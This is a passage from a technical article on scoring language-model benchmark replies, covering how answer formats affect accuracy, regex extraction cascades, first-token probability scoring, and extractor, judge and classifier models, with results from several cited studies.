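In 2024 researchers disagreed about whether such formats damage reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, using plain text, instructions to follow a format such as JSON, and "JSON mode", a setting that makes the model return JSON. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format got stricter. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers. One cause of the losses was the order of the fields. On the Last Letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before its reasoning.

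In November 2024, .txt, a company that makes structured-generation software, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts weren't comparable. A JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt also rescored one set of stored plain-text replies to Last Letter. A strict pattern gave 35%, the second model that Tam and colleagues had used as an extractor gave 57%, and a longer list of patterns gave 61%. The strict pattern rejected replies such as "The answer is AAA R."

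Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B using the same JSON prompt both times, and it scored 77% with the constraint and 73% without it. The difference is six questions out of 150, so the result is better evidence that the constraint does no serious damage than that it helps.

Later tests separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four formats on mathematics, science and logic questions. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or nothing when asked for a format. In Snorkel AI's *Parsing isn't neutral* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 did worse in rigid JSON, while Claude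 Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini performed about the same.

Enforcing a format can still sharply reduce accuracy. When software forced GPT-5.4-nano to use XML, another notation with named fields, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Part of the apparent damage to reasoning was extraction error. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with fixed rules and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. The rules had marked some correct answers wrong, such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the reference answer was "3,5,7". When they used a model judge instead, the average loss fell to 6.6 points.

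Nguyen, Silva and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' study, but the two papers score replies differently. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in the wrong format, so enforcing the format could recover little lost credit. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues gave no such credit, and they counted even valid JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in the marks that set off computer code. Under these rules, Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% when the software enforced JSON. The parser could read only 0.2% of the model's replies without enforcement, so most of that gain came from making the replies readable to the parser.

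Both papers support letting the model reason before it has to format anything. In Lee and colleagues' tests, getting a free-text answer and then asking the model to reformat it beat asking for a formatted reply at once in 42 of 72 comparisons and did worse in two. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model does both in one reply, writing freely until it produces a trigger token that starts the format constraint. With this method and no examples, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on Last Letter, against 2.0% with JSON from the start. Kurt had got 77% from the same model in JSON with a worked example and a clearer prompt, so a low JSON score may be due more to the prompt than to JSON.

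### When the prompt is not in English

There is less direct evidence on prompts in other languages. If a benchmark is meant to show how well a model serves speakers of a language, the instructions should normally be in that language, like the questions. But in UrduMMLU, a few small models broke the format far more often when the instructions were in Urdu, so English instructions are worth trying too. An evaluator can run both versions on a sample and report both if the results differ much.

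When a benchmark is translated, the option labels should be the same characters in every version. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) changed the style of the option labels on MMLU and a harder version of it, and Phi-3 models' scores fell to nearly 0% with some styles. If the Russian version of a benchmark used Cyrillic labels and the English version used Latin ones, a difference in scores could come from the labels.

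An evaluator should leave the marker untranslated, as UrduMMLU does with its field names, and quote it exactly in the instruction. UrduMMLU didn't test a translated marker, so it can't show whether one would have worked better. A model writing in Spanish may still put "Respuesta final:", so the extractor should also accept a translation that a native speaker has checked in advance.

### A prompt for the dinner question

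The following prompt is for a test of knowledge about customs, where the format itself is not under test.

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| "This question is about what most people in [country] think." | Customs vary, and this tells the model to report the usual view. |
| "Is it acceptable there to start eating before the elders do?" | It asks about one custom in one place, so remarks about other habits are clearly not the answer. |
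| "A. Acceptable. B. Not acceptable. C. There is no custom about this." | Option C replaces "neutral", which a model could take to mean that people differ. |
| "First explain your answer in one to three sentences." | Hedges go here, before the answer, and the reply stays short. |
| "Then write a last line with 'Final answer:' and one letter." | The phrase is rare in ordinary prose, and "one letter" rules out "A or B". |
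| "If you do not know, write 'Final answer: unsure'." | The extractor can tell an admission of ignorance from a reply that ran out of room. |

The last line is open to debate. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model "You must pick an answer choice", which should produce fewer blanks but more guesses. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) instead reserves labels for uncertainty inside the required box. The second approach suits questions about customs better, because forcing the model to pick a letter would hide which questions it couldn't answer. "Unsure" scores zero, so a model that guesses will still score somewhat higher than one that answers "Unsure".

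The prompt has no worked examples because the format is simple enough to describe. If a model keeps missing the last line, an evaluator can add one example for each option, in the exact format of the reply, so that the model doesn't learn to favour one letter. Constrained decoding can also enforce the format of the last line alone. Red Hat (2025) describes a feature of the vLLM software that applies a schema to only part of a reply. The permitted answers must then include "unsure" as well as the three letters.

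## Reading the answer with fixed rules or token probabilities

Some replies won't end with the line the prompt asked for, so an extractor usually needs more than one way to find the answer. Programmers normally write its rules as regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. For the dinner prompt, the first rule could be:

`Final answer:\s*\(?([ABC]|unsure)\b`

The program looks for the exact text "Final answer:". `\s*` then allows any number of spaces, including none, and `\(?` allows an opening bracket. `[ABC]|unsure` matches one of the three letters or the word "unsure", and the round brackets around it mark the part that the program should return. `\b` requires the word to end there, so the letter can't be the start of a longer word.

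Without `\b`, the program would read "Final answer: Both are fine" as B. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* includes a pattern with this flaw. The pattern looks for "the answer is" and takes the next letter from a to z, capital or not, so "The answer is acceptable" gives "a". This probably did little harm, because the study had a second model read every reply and used the patterns only when that model returned nothing.

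### Building a cascade

A cascade is a list of rules, with the most reliable first. The program tries each rule only if the ones above it found nothing. One for the dinner question might look like this:

| Step | What the program does | A reply it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the text | Removes any separate reasoning section, bold marks and LaTeX commands | `**Final answer:** $\text{B}$` |
| Rule 1 | Looks for a letter or "unsure" after "Final answer:" | "Final answer: B" |
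| Rule 2 | Looks for a letter after "answer is" | "So the answer is (B)." |
| Rule 3 | Looks for the text of an option | "Not acceptable." |
| Rule 4 | Looks for a capital A, B or C standing alone | "I'd go with B." |
| Otherwise | Reports "no answer found" | "It depends on the family." |

The first rule has to include "unsure". Otherwise the program would skip "Final answer: unsure" and might record a letter from the explanation as the model's answer.

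The cleaning step matters because models add formatting to their answers. Jo and colleagues show a Qwen3-32B reply that ended with the text of an option inside several LaTeX commands, without its letter. Their strictest rule found no answer. A broader version also missed the ending, but returned an earlier answer from the model's reasoning. *SpatialViz-Bench* uses two stages of patterns, from answer tags to phrases such as "final answer", but warns that they will still miss some replies.

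### First match or last match

A pattern may match several times in one reply. Taking the last match is usually safer, because a model may list the options, try one and then switch to another. All five of Jo and colleagues' rules take the last match, and so does *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* when it looks for its closing phrase. *EffGen* (2026), a paper on agents built from small language models, takes the first letter but searches only the final answer.

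A rule that takes the last option letter in a reply would extract A from "Final answer: B, because A ignores the elders", although the answer given is B. A good rule finds the last answer marker, such as "Final answer:", and takes the first option letter after it.

Option text is harder to search for because it often appears without a marker. The table compares four ways of searching for "acceptable" (A) and "not acceptable" (B). In the first two, the program searches the whole reply for one label and searches for the other only if it doesn't find the first. In the last two, it reads the reply once from left to right and records each label it finds.

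| Reply | "Acceptable" first | Longest label first | One scan, first label | One scan, last label | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most families would see this as not acceptable, though younger people in cities may not mind." | A | B | B | B | B |
| "Most families call it not acceptable, though in cities it is acceptable." | A | B | B | A | B |
| "Visitors may find it acceptable, but most families call it not acceptable." | A | B | A | B | B |
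| "Guidebooks call it not acceptable, but most families find it acceptable." | A | B | B | A | A |
| "It isn't acceptable in most homes." | A | A | A | A | B |

Only the search that starts with the shorter label misreads the original dinner reply, shown in the top row. A single scan avoids that error without sorting the labels by length, because it reaches "not" before "acceptable". Taking the last label fails when the closing clause mentions the other view. None of the four rules handles "isn't acceptable" correctly, and adding a pattern for it would still miss "hardly acceptable" and "far from acceptable".

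A cautious extractor would therefore accept option text only when it follows a marker or is the whole reply. This would produce more extraction failures, but a person or a second model can read those replies later. A misreading is harder to catch because it looks like any other answer in the results file.

### The English article "A"

Rule 4 in the cascade, `\b[ABC]\b`, would match the first word of "A guest should wait for the elders" and record option A, although the sentence supports B. If the program also ignores case, every use of the word "a" in the reply becomes a possible answer.

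The program could ignore any A that comes before a lower-case word, but that would block "A is right" as well as "A guest". When the program mistakes the article "A" for an answer, it always records A, so a model gains on questions where A is the reference answer and loses on the others. The effect on its score therefore depends partly on how the designers ordered the options.

### How often fixed rules fail

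Rules can work very well when answers are short and the format is simple. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave several models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and used a regular expression to extract their answers. In a manual check of 100 replies per model, the extraction was correct at least 98% of the time for each model. The check counted a result of "no answer" as correct when the model had refused to choose.

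Results vary more on harder benchmarks. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used a four-rule cascade on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They had replaced the option letters with dashes and asked models to repeat the text of the chosen option, so their rules extract a phrase. The program tries them in this order:

1. Take everything after the last "answer is".
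2. Take everything after the last "Answer:".
3. Look for the full text of any option.
4. Take the last sentence of the reply.

A small model then picks the option closest in meaning to the extracted phrase.

For ten of the 13 models, the first rule found a phrase in more than 95% of replies. The figure was 91.8% for gpt-oss-20b, and only 83.8% and 72.8% for two DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek figures were lower mainly because those models often left out spaces, and the rule requires one after "is". The last rule handled 9.8% and 17.1% of their replies.

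Nowak and colleagues report that the cascade extracted nothing from only one reply in the experiment. But almost any text has a last sentence to extract, so this doesn't show that the extracted answers were right. MMLU-Pro's own code picks an option at random when its patterns fail. With ten options, a model gets a point for about one in ten replies that match no pattern, including refusals.

The largest set of failure rates comes from *BERT-as-a-Judge*, in which Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks. They told each model to conclude with "Final answer:" and used a regular expression to find that line. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of replies in which the expression found no answer. The ARC-Easy questions are school science, and the GPQA questions are graduate-level science.

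| Model | ARC-Easy | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| SmolLM 135M | 98.4 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 40.6 | 68.2 |

Failure rates varied by model and benchmark. The small SmolLM almost never produced a readable line on multiple-choice questions. OLMo-3 32B produced one on nearly every easy question but on fewer than half of the GPQA questions. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may explain part of that drop, since harder questions tend to need longer working. The limit is unlikely to explain the Llama-3 70B result on MATH, because the 8B model in the same family failed on only 18.5%. The larger model had probably learned a different way to end its mathematics replies.

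Fixed rules can find a correct answer and still mark it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues required the extracted text to match the reference letter exactly, so "Final answer: B) Not acceptable" could fail because of the extra words. Qwen-3 32B scored 27.9 points lower on MMLU under these rules than under a model judge. Almost all of that loss came from the comparison with the reference letter, since the regular expression failed to find an answer in only 0.1% of the model's replies.

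### What the last rules in a cascade do

Later rules extract answers from more replies but make more mistakes. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) checked their extractor by hand on 500 replies to simple arithmetic tasks.

| Where the rule looks | Share of replies it handled | Rate of wrong extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Inside `\boxed{}` | 68.4% | 0.3% |
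| After a phrase such as "the answer is" | 22.3% | 1.8% |
| In a block of computer code | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| In the last line | 4.2% | 8.7% |

The last-line rule handled only about 21 replies, so its error rate is based on roughly two mistakes. The pattern is still plausible, because the rule accepts any number near the end of a reply, and that position is weak evidence that the number is the answer.

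The full cascade succeeded on 98.7% of replies. Srivastava and colleagues divide the failures into contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in thousands of tokens (31%) and broken output such as endless repetition (22%). The three causes are useful to know about, but the shares are not reliable, because 1.3% of 500 replies is six or seven, and no split of six or seven gives those percentages.

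Their extractor also checks whether each candidate is a plausible answer, which can stop it from returning a number that the model merely copied from the question. But some of the checks can cause scoring errors. For a median, the extractor rejects any number that appears in the original list, even though the median of 2, 5, 5 and 9 is 5. For a division, it requires the candidate to be close to the true result. It could therefore reject the model's wrong final answer and find the right number elsewhere in the working, giving the model credit for an answer it had abandoned. To avoid this, plausibility checks should use only the question and not the reference answer.

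Unfinished replies show the same trade-off. In Jo and colleagues' tests, between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies reached the token limit while still in the reasoning section. For each model, the researchers used the rule that had given it the highest overall score. Rules that searched for a phrase such as "the answer is" found nothing in 31% to 55% of the unfinished replies. Rules that searched for a capital letter found nothing in only 4% to 8%, but 54% and 66% of all the unfinished replies then counted as wrong answers. Recording "no answer found" is usually more accurate for unfinished replies.

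### Numbers and formulas

Mathematical answers add another problem because the same value can be written correctly in many ways. One half can be written as 1/2, 2/4, 0.5 or `\frac{1}{2}`. The extractor has to find the answer, convert it into a form a program can calculate with, and compare it with the reference.

To score numeric answers, *EffGen* takes the last number in the final answer, removes commas, rounds to two decimal places and accepts a difference of less than 0.01. This works for most school problems, where the answers are whole numbers. But the pattern printed in the paper doesn't match a minus sign or a fraction bar, so −5 would become 5 and 3/4 would become 4. The tolerance is also too large for small values. If the reference answer is a probability of 0.004, an answer of 0.001 would count as correct.

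Removing units requires similar care. Dropping "cm" from "12 cm" is harmless if the question asked for centimetres. If the question left the unit open, the scorer would treat 12 cm and 12 m as the same answer, and 1.2 m and 120 cm as different answers even though they are equal.

Symbolic comparison handles formulas better. A program such as SymPy, a free algebra library, converts both answers into expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the result is zero, they are equal. Suppose the reference answer is 14 + 7√2 and the model writes 7(2 + √2). The strings differ, but

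14 + 7√2 − 7(2 + √2) = 14 + 7√2 − 14 − 7√2 = 0.

A scorer that compares answers symbolically can still make serious errors. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included 1,324 difficult problems from the MATH dataset. Models saw five worked examples and had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." SymPy then converted the answer for comparison. In the forum post *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked the company to check a suspicious result and passed on another user's observation that the scorer was counting correct answers as invalid. The leaderboard's staff replied that this model and others like it didn't follow the format of the examples.

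Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the repair. The company replaced the scorer with Math-Verify, its own library for extracting and comparing mathematical answers. The old scorer had failed at every stage:

| Stage | Example | Old scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | Found nothing |
| Converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Kept only 0 |
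| Converting it | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Found nothing |
| Comparing it | "k = 1" with 1 | Not equal |
| Comparing it | 1/3 with 0.333333 | Not equal |

Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models that developers had submitted. On average, a model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`, which the old scorer couldn't read. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), probably because many of those answers are sets or matrices.

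These gains show how much the old scorer underrated the models, but Hugging Face doesn't report how many wrong answers the new one accepts. Symbolic comparison can be too lenient. If a question asks for 6/8 in its simplest form, a model can repeat 6/8 without simplifying it and still match the value of the correct answer, 3/4. Accepting 0.333333 for 1/3 is also debatable when the question asks for an exact value.

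Math-Verify doesn't guarantee correct scores, either. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used it for their mathematics tasks, and their scorer still rejected a reply ending "Final answer: `\( \boxed{45} \)`" when the reference answer was 45. Evaluators should test the whole scoring process on real model replies.

### Scoring the first token instead

Another method avoids parsing because it doesn't use the written reply at all. As Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the option letters at the point where the reply would begin. For the dinner question, the chosen answer is

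â = the option o in {A, B, C} with the highest P(o | prompt).

Reading the answer from token probabilities takes little compute because the model calculates only one step. It also gives an answer to every question, so extraction never fails.

The first-token method can give the wrong answer when the model would start its reply with something other than a letter. Suppose the probability of starting with "Most" is 97%, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%. The method picks A because it compares only the letters, which together have 3% of the probability. The model's full reply would be "Most families would see this as not acceptable", which means B.

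Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make such openings far more likely than any alternative. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K problems, while the untuned version spread its probability more widely. GSM8K problems are not multiple-choice, but if a model opened its replies to the dinner question in the same way, the three letters would share at most 0.005 of the probability.

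First-token scoring can also mistake the article "A" for an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is an article but matches a valid option letter.

### How often the first token and the text disagree

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on MMLU in 2024. They prompted the models for a single letter and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply.

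| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The difference in accuracy understates how often the methods disagree. For Mistral 7B, the methods gave different answers to 15.1% of the questions, yet their scores were only 0.8 points apart. Each method would also give a noticeably different list of the questions the model could answer.

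Refusals account for some of the differences between the first-token choice and the written answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but the first-token method still recorded a choice for each one. Examples in the prompt can also distort the choice. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B opinion questions with a sample format that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time. It picked C 32.1% of the time when the prompt had no sample and instead told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

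*Look at the Text* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by varying the prompts. Written answers were more stable than first-token choices, except in Mistral, where the two usually matched and were about equally stable.

The problem also appears in newer models. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked the model to forecast how many out of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave almost all its probability to "A" because it was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together received about five trillionths of the probability, but the scorer still compared them and returned a forecast.

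Across three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts ranked no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49 (0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect). When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number was the natural next token, the AUC rose to 0.62. In a separate test, deleting the quoted instruction stopped all three models from starting with an answer letter.

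The prompt was unusual because it gave two competing instructions, which an ordinary multiple-choice question does not. But a results file that stored only the chosen option would not show the failure.

### Checking the probabilities before using them

Guo and colleagues propose a check that needs no reference answers. They add up the probabilities of the first tokens of all permitted answers and call the total the option mass. In the invented dinner example, the option mass is 3%. They treat a median below 50% as a warning that the model is often about to write something other than a permitted answer.

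Comparing the options' probabilities can still be informative when the option mass is low. In another test, Qwen3 models judged whether their own answers were true or false. The words "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but comparing their probabilities still gave an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. An evaluator who finds a low option mass should therefore read some of the written replies before trusting or discarding the scores.

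Spaces can also change the result. Depending on the model and the prompt, the token for an option may be "B" or a space followed by "B", and these have separate probabilities. According to Guo and colleagues, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that this choice changed accuracy by up to 11% and recommends keeping the space with the letter. If the space is a token of its own, every option may begin with the same token, and the first-token method then can't tell them apart.

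Starting the reply with "Final answer:" makes a letter much more likely to come next and avoids most of the problems caused by "Sure" and the article "A". But it also means the model can't reason before answering.

Some evaluators compare whole answers instead of first tokens. They add each candidate answer to the prompt and take the one with the highest total probability as the model's answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 models, which averaged 39.9% on MMLU with this method, 59.4% when they had to write only a final-answer line, and 62.0% when they could reason first. Most of the gap therefore comes from scoring candidates instead of letting the model write, and little comes from the lack of reasoning.

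Neither method works when a company withholds token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, could get probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, but none from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1.

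## Reading the answer with another model

Companies that withhold token probabilities still return text, and a second language model can interpret that text much as a person would, recognizing, for example, that "hardly acceptable" means "not acceptable". Evaluators use a second model in four main ways. The table shows what each would ideally do with the reply "Most families would see this as not acceptable, though younger people in cities may not mind", where option B is "Not acceptable".

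| Method | What the model reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Trained extractor | Question, options and reply | B |
| Restated answer | Question, options and reply, followed by "Answer:" | B |
| Model judge | Question, reply and reference answer | "True" |
| Trained classifier | Question, reply and reference answer | A probability that the reply is correct, such as 0.97 |

After an extractor pulls out the answer, or the answer is restated, a program compares it with the reference answer. A judge or classifier makes that comparison itself, so the results file contains a verdict but not the option that the tested model chose.

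### A small model trained to extract

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, trained 19 small language models to do nothing but find answers. The models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that give a rough measure of a model's size. xFinder reads the question, the reply, the type of answer expected (a letter, a short text, a category or a number) and the permitted answers. It then looks for a sentence that gives the final answer in one of three forms:

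- the answer alone, such as "B";
- a stock phrase, such as "The answer is B";
- the question turned into a statement, such as "Starting before the elders is not acceptable."

If several sentences qualify and the reply contains step-by-step reasoning, xFinder should take the one that follows the reasoning. If it can't identify a single answer, it should return "[No valid answer]".

The training set had 26,900 replies. GPT-4 labelled each reply twice, using different prompts, and people relabelled every mathematics reply and every reply whose two labels differed. The researchers also added or removed options in half of the lettered questions and reworded some of the answer phrases, so that the models would learn more than a few fixed formats.

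They tested the result on 4,482 replies to 11 tasks not in the training set, with labels from two rounds of human annotation. OpenCompass and LM Eval Harness are widely used programs for running benchmarks. The OpenCompass figures cover only letters and mathematics.

| Method | Extracted the right answer | Gave the right mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass rules | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| LM Eval Harness rules | 67.8% | 85.9% |
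| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The marks are more accurate than the extractions because a misreading that replaces one wrong answer with another doesn't change the mark.

xFinder was also cheap. On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the smaller model read 200 replies in about 11 seconds. Reading 800 replies cost about $0.02, compared with about $5 for GPT-4. But fixed rules sometimes do just as well. On GSM8K, three sets of rules gave Llama 3 8B scores of 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%, and xFinder gave it 80.2%.

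GPT-4's poor result is weak evidence of how newer general models would perform. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used Qwen3 30B as an extractor with a prompt for each type of answer, and it was 95% to 99% accurate in human checks, depending on the task. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) replaced the separate rules for each benchmark with a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

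*LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, reports 98% to 99% accuracy for its extractor. GPT-4o checked 100 extractions and flagged five, and a person then read those five and ten others. The person found one ambiguous case and one clear error, in which the extractor missed that the tested model had changed its answer partway through. Only GPT-4o checked the other 85, so the true error rate could be higher.

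### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues propose a method called Answer Regeneration, which needs no specially trained extractor:

1. The model reasons about the question and replies as usual.
2. The evaluator sends the question and the whole reply back to the same model, switches off its reasoning mode and adds "Answer:" at the end.
3. For lettered questions, the program takes the option letter with the highest probability. For other questions, the model writes a short answer that a simple rule can read.

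This makes first-token scoring usable for reasoning models, because the reasoning is already in the prompt when the program compares the letters. However, every question needs a second call, in which the model outputs very little but has to read its whole reply again.

The researchers compared the method with whichever of their five extraction rules gave each model its highest MMLU score.

| Model | Best rule | Restated answer |
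|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% |

The researchers also labelled 300 replies on which the rule and the restated answer differed, because a higher score doesn't prove that the method reads replies more accurately. The restated answer agreed with the human label much more often. The evidence from GSM8K is weaker. Restating raised the score for four of the five models but lowered it for Qwen3-8B, from 91.9% to 91.1%. In a human check of GSM8K disagreements, the restated answer was correct in 16.3% of cases and the rule's answer in 6.1%, so usually neither answer was correct.

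The main risk is that the model will produce a new answer instead of repeating its old one. Jo and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method can return a letter when the reasoning stopped before reaching an answer. An annotator following the rule for the dinner question would record "no answer" for such a reply, and the model would get extra points for an answer it could have given but didn't.

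This risk is easier to see when a different model does the second step. Qwen3-32B's answers scored 86.3% when the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B restated them, close to the 87.1% they scored when Qwen3-32B restated them itself. This suggests that the second step is mostly reading. But R1-Llama-8B's answers scored 68.8% when it restated them itself and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Qwen3-8B may be a better reader, or it may have supplied answers that R1-Llama-8B never gave. Jo and colleagues recommend using the tested model for both steps.

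### Giving a judge the reference answer

A model judge reads the question, the reply and the reference answer, then marks the reply correct or incorrect. It is most useful when there are no fixed options, as with the riddle whose reference answer is *Schicksalstag*. A judge can accept "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" even if nobody listed that wording in advance.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used the model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 to mark the replies in their study of 36 models. Eleven people gave 3,212 marks on a random sample, which agreed with Nemotron's 97.5% of the time. The researchers then measured how often methods that need less computation gave the same mark as Nemotron. SQuAD-v2 asks questions about a given passage, and JudgeLM is a family of models trained specifically for grading.

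| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SQuAD-v2 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 88.1% | 68.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B as judge | 50.2% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 58.7% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 66.6% | 73.5% | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 14B as judge | 98.6% | 95.3% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge (a trained classifier) | 98.5% | 93.5% | 89.3% | 93.7% |

The smallest judge did worse than fixed rules on all four benchmarks, and JudgeLM did worse on all but GPQA. Accuracy improved little beyond about 10 billion parameters, and asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict didn't help. Reasoning did help GPT-4 in Yu and colleagues' test, raising the accuracy of its marks from 84.2% to 88.4%.

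Even a fairly large model can judge answers very badly when given the wrong prompt. Jo and colleagues had several models grade answers to TriviaQA questions using a long prompt. Qwen3-14B accepted 49.5% of Qwen3-32B's answers, R1-Llama-8B accepted 93.9%, and Qwen3-32B itself accepted only 3.1%.

On samples of 100 answers that a human reader also marked, the judge Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 answers the human accepted, and another judge, R1-Llama-8B, accepted 64 of the 70 the human rejected. Anyone who saw only the final scores could have mistaken the effect of the judge's marking for a difference in the tested model's knowledge.

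### A classifier instead of a judge

BERT-as-a-Judge is a 210-million-parameter encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and returns a score instead of writing a reply. It counts a reply as correct if the score is above 0.5. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained it on about a million replies that Nemotron had marked, which took about 20 hours of processing on graphics chips. A tenth of the data was enough for multiple-choice and mathematics questions.

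The classifier's marks matched Nemotron's on 97.7% of multiple-choice replies, 93.9% of mathematics replies and 89.2% of answers taken from a passage, compared with 88.8%, 87.3% and 73.0% for fixed rules. It takes about 0.2 seconds per reply on a laptop CPU, so it could mark 10,000 replies in just over half an hour.

These figures probably make the classifier look slightly better than it is. It was trained and tested on Nemotron's marks, so it is scored as correct when it repeats one of Nemotron's mistakes. The effect should be small, because people agreed with Nemotron so often, but it makes differences of a point or so between methods hard to interpret.

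An evaluator can save computing time by using the classifier only when fixed rules find no answer. If the rules fail on 20% of replies, this cuts the computing time to about a fifth. It also loses most of the benefit on multiple-choice questions, where this method was 90.5% accurate, compared with 97.7% for the classifier alone. This method does not run the classifier on replies in which the rules find the right answer but fail to match it to the reference.

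The training replies should also resemble the ones the model will mark. A version trained on replies that were meant to end with "Final answer:" was 94.0% accurate on free-form multiple-choice replies, compared with 97.6% for a version trained on free-form replies.

### Combining a model with rules

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* used a model and rules together to score replies from versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. For most of the multiple-choice benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini read every reply with a prompt that told it to:

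- return a letter if the reply clearly chose one option, whether by letter or by wording;
- return "NONE" if the reply refused, asked for clarification or ranked several options;
- ignore letters in explanations of why other options were wrong.

If the model reading the reply failed to extract an answer, a series of rules served as the fallback. For BBQ, a test of social bias, the rules ran first, and GPT-4o-mini read a reply only if all of them failed. For a set of questions about personal disputes, rules alone searched the first 150 characters of the reply for a verdict. GPT-4o-mini judged replies to open questions and was shown the reference answer.

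The pipeline produced a score for 101,977 of 102,048 replies, or 99.9%. The other 71 did not count towards accuracy, but they are too few to affect it much.

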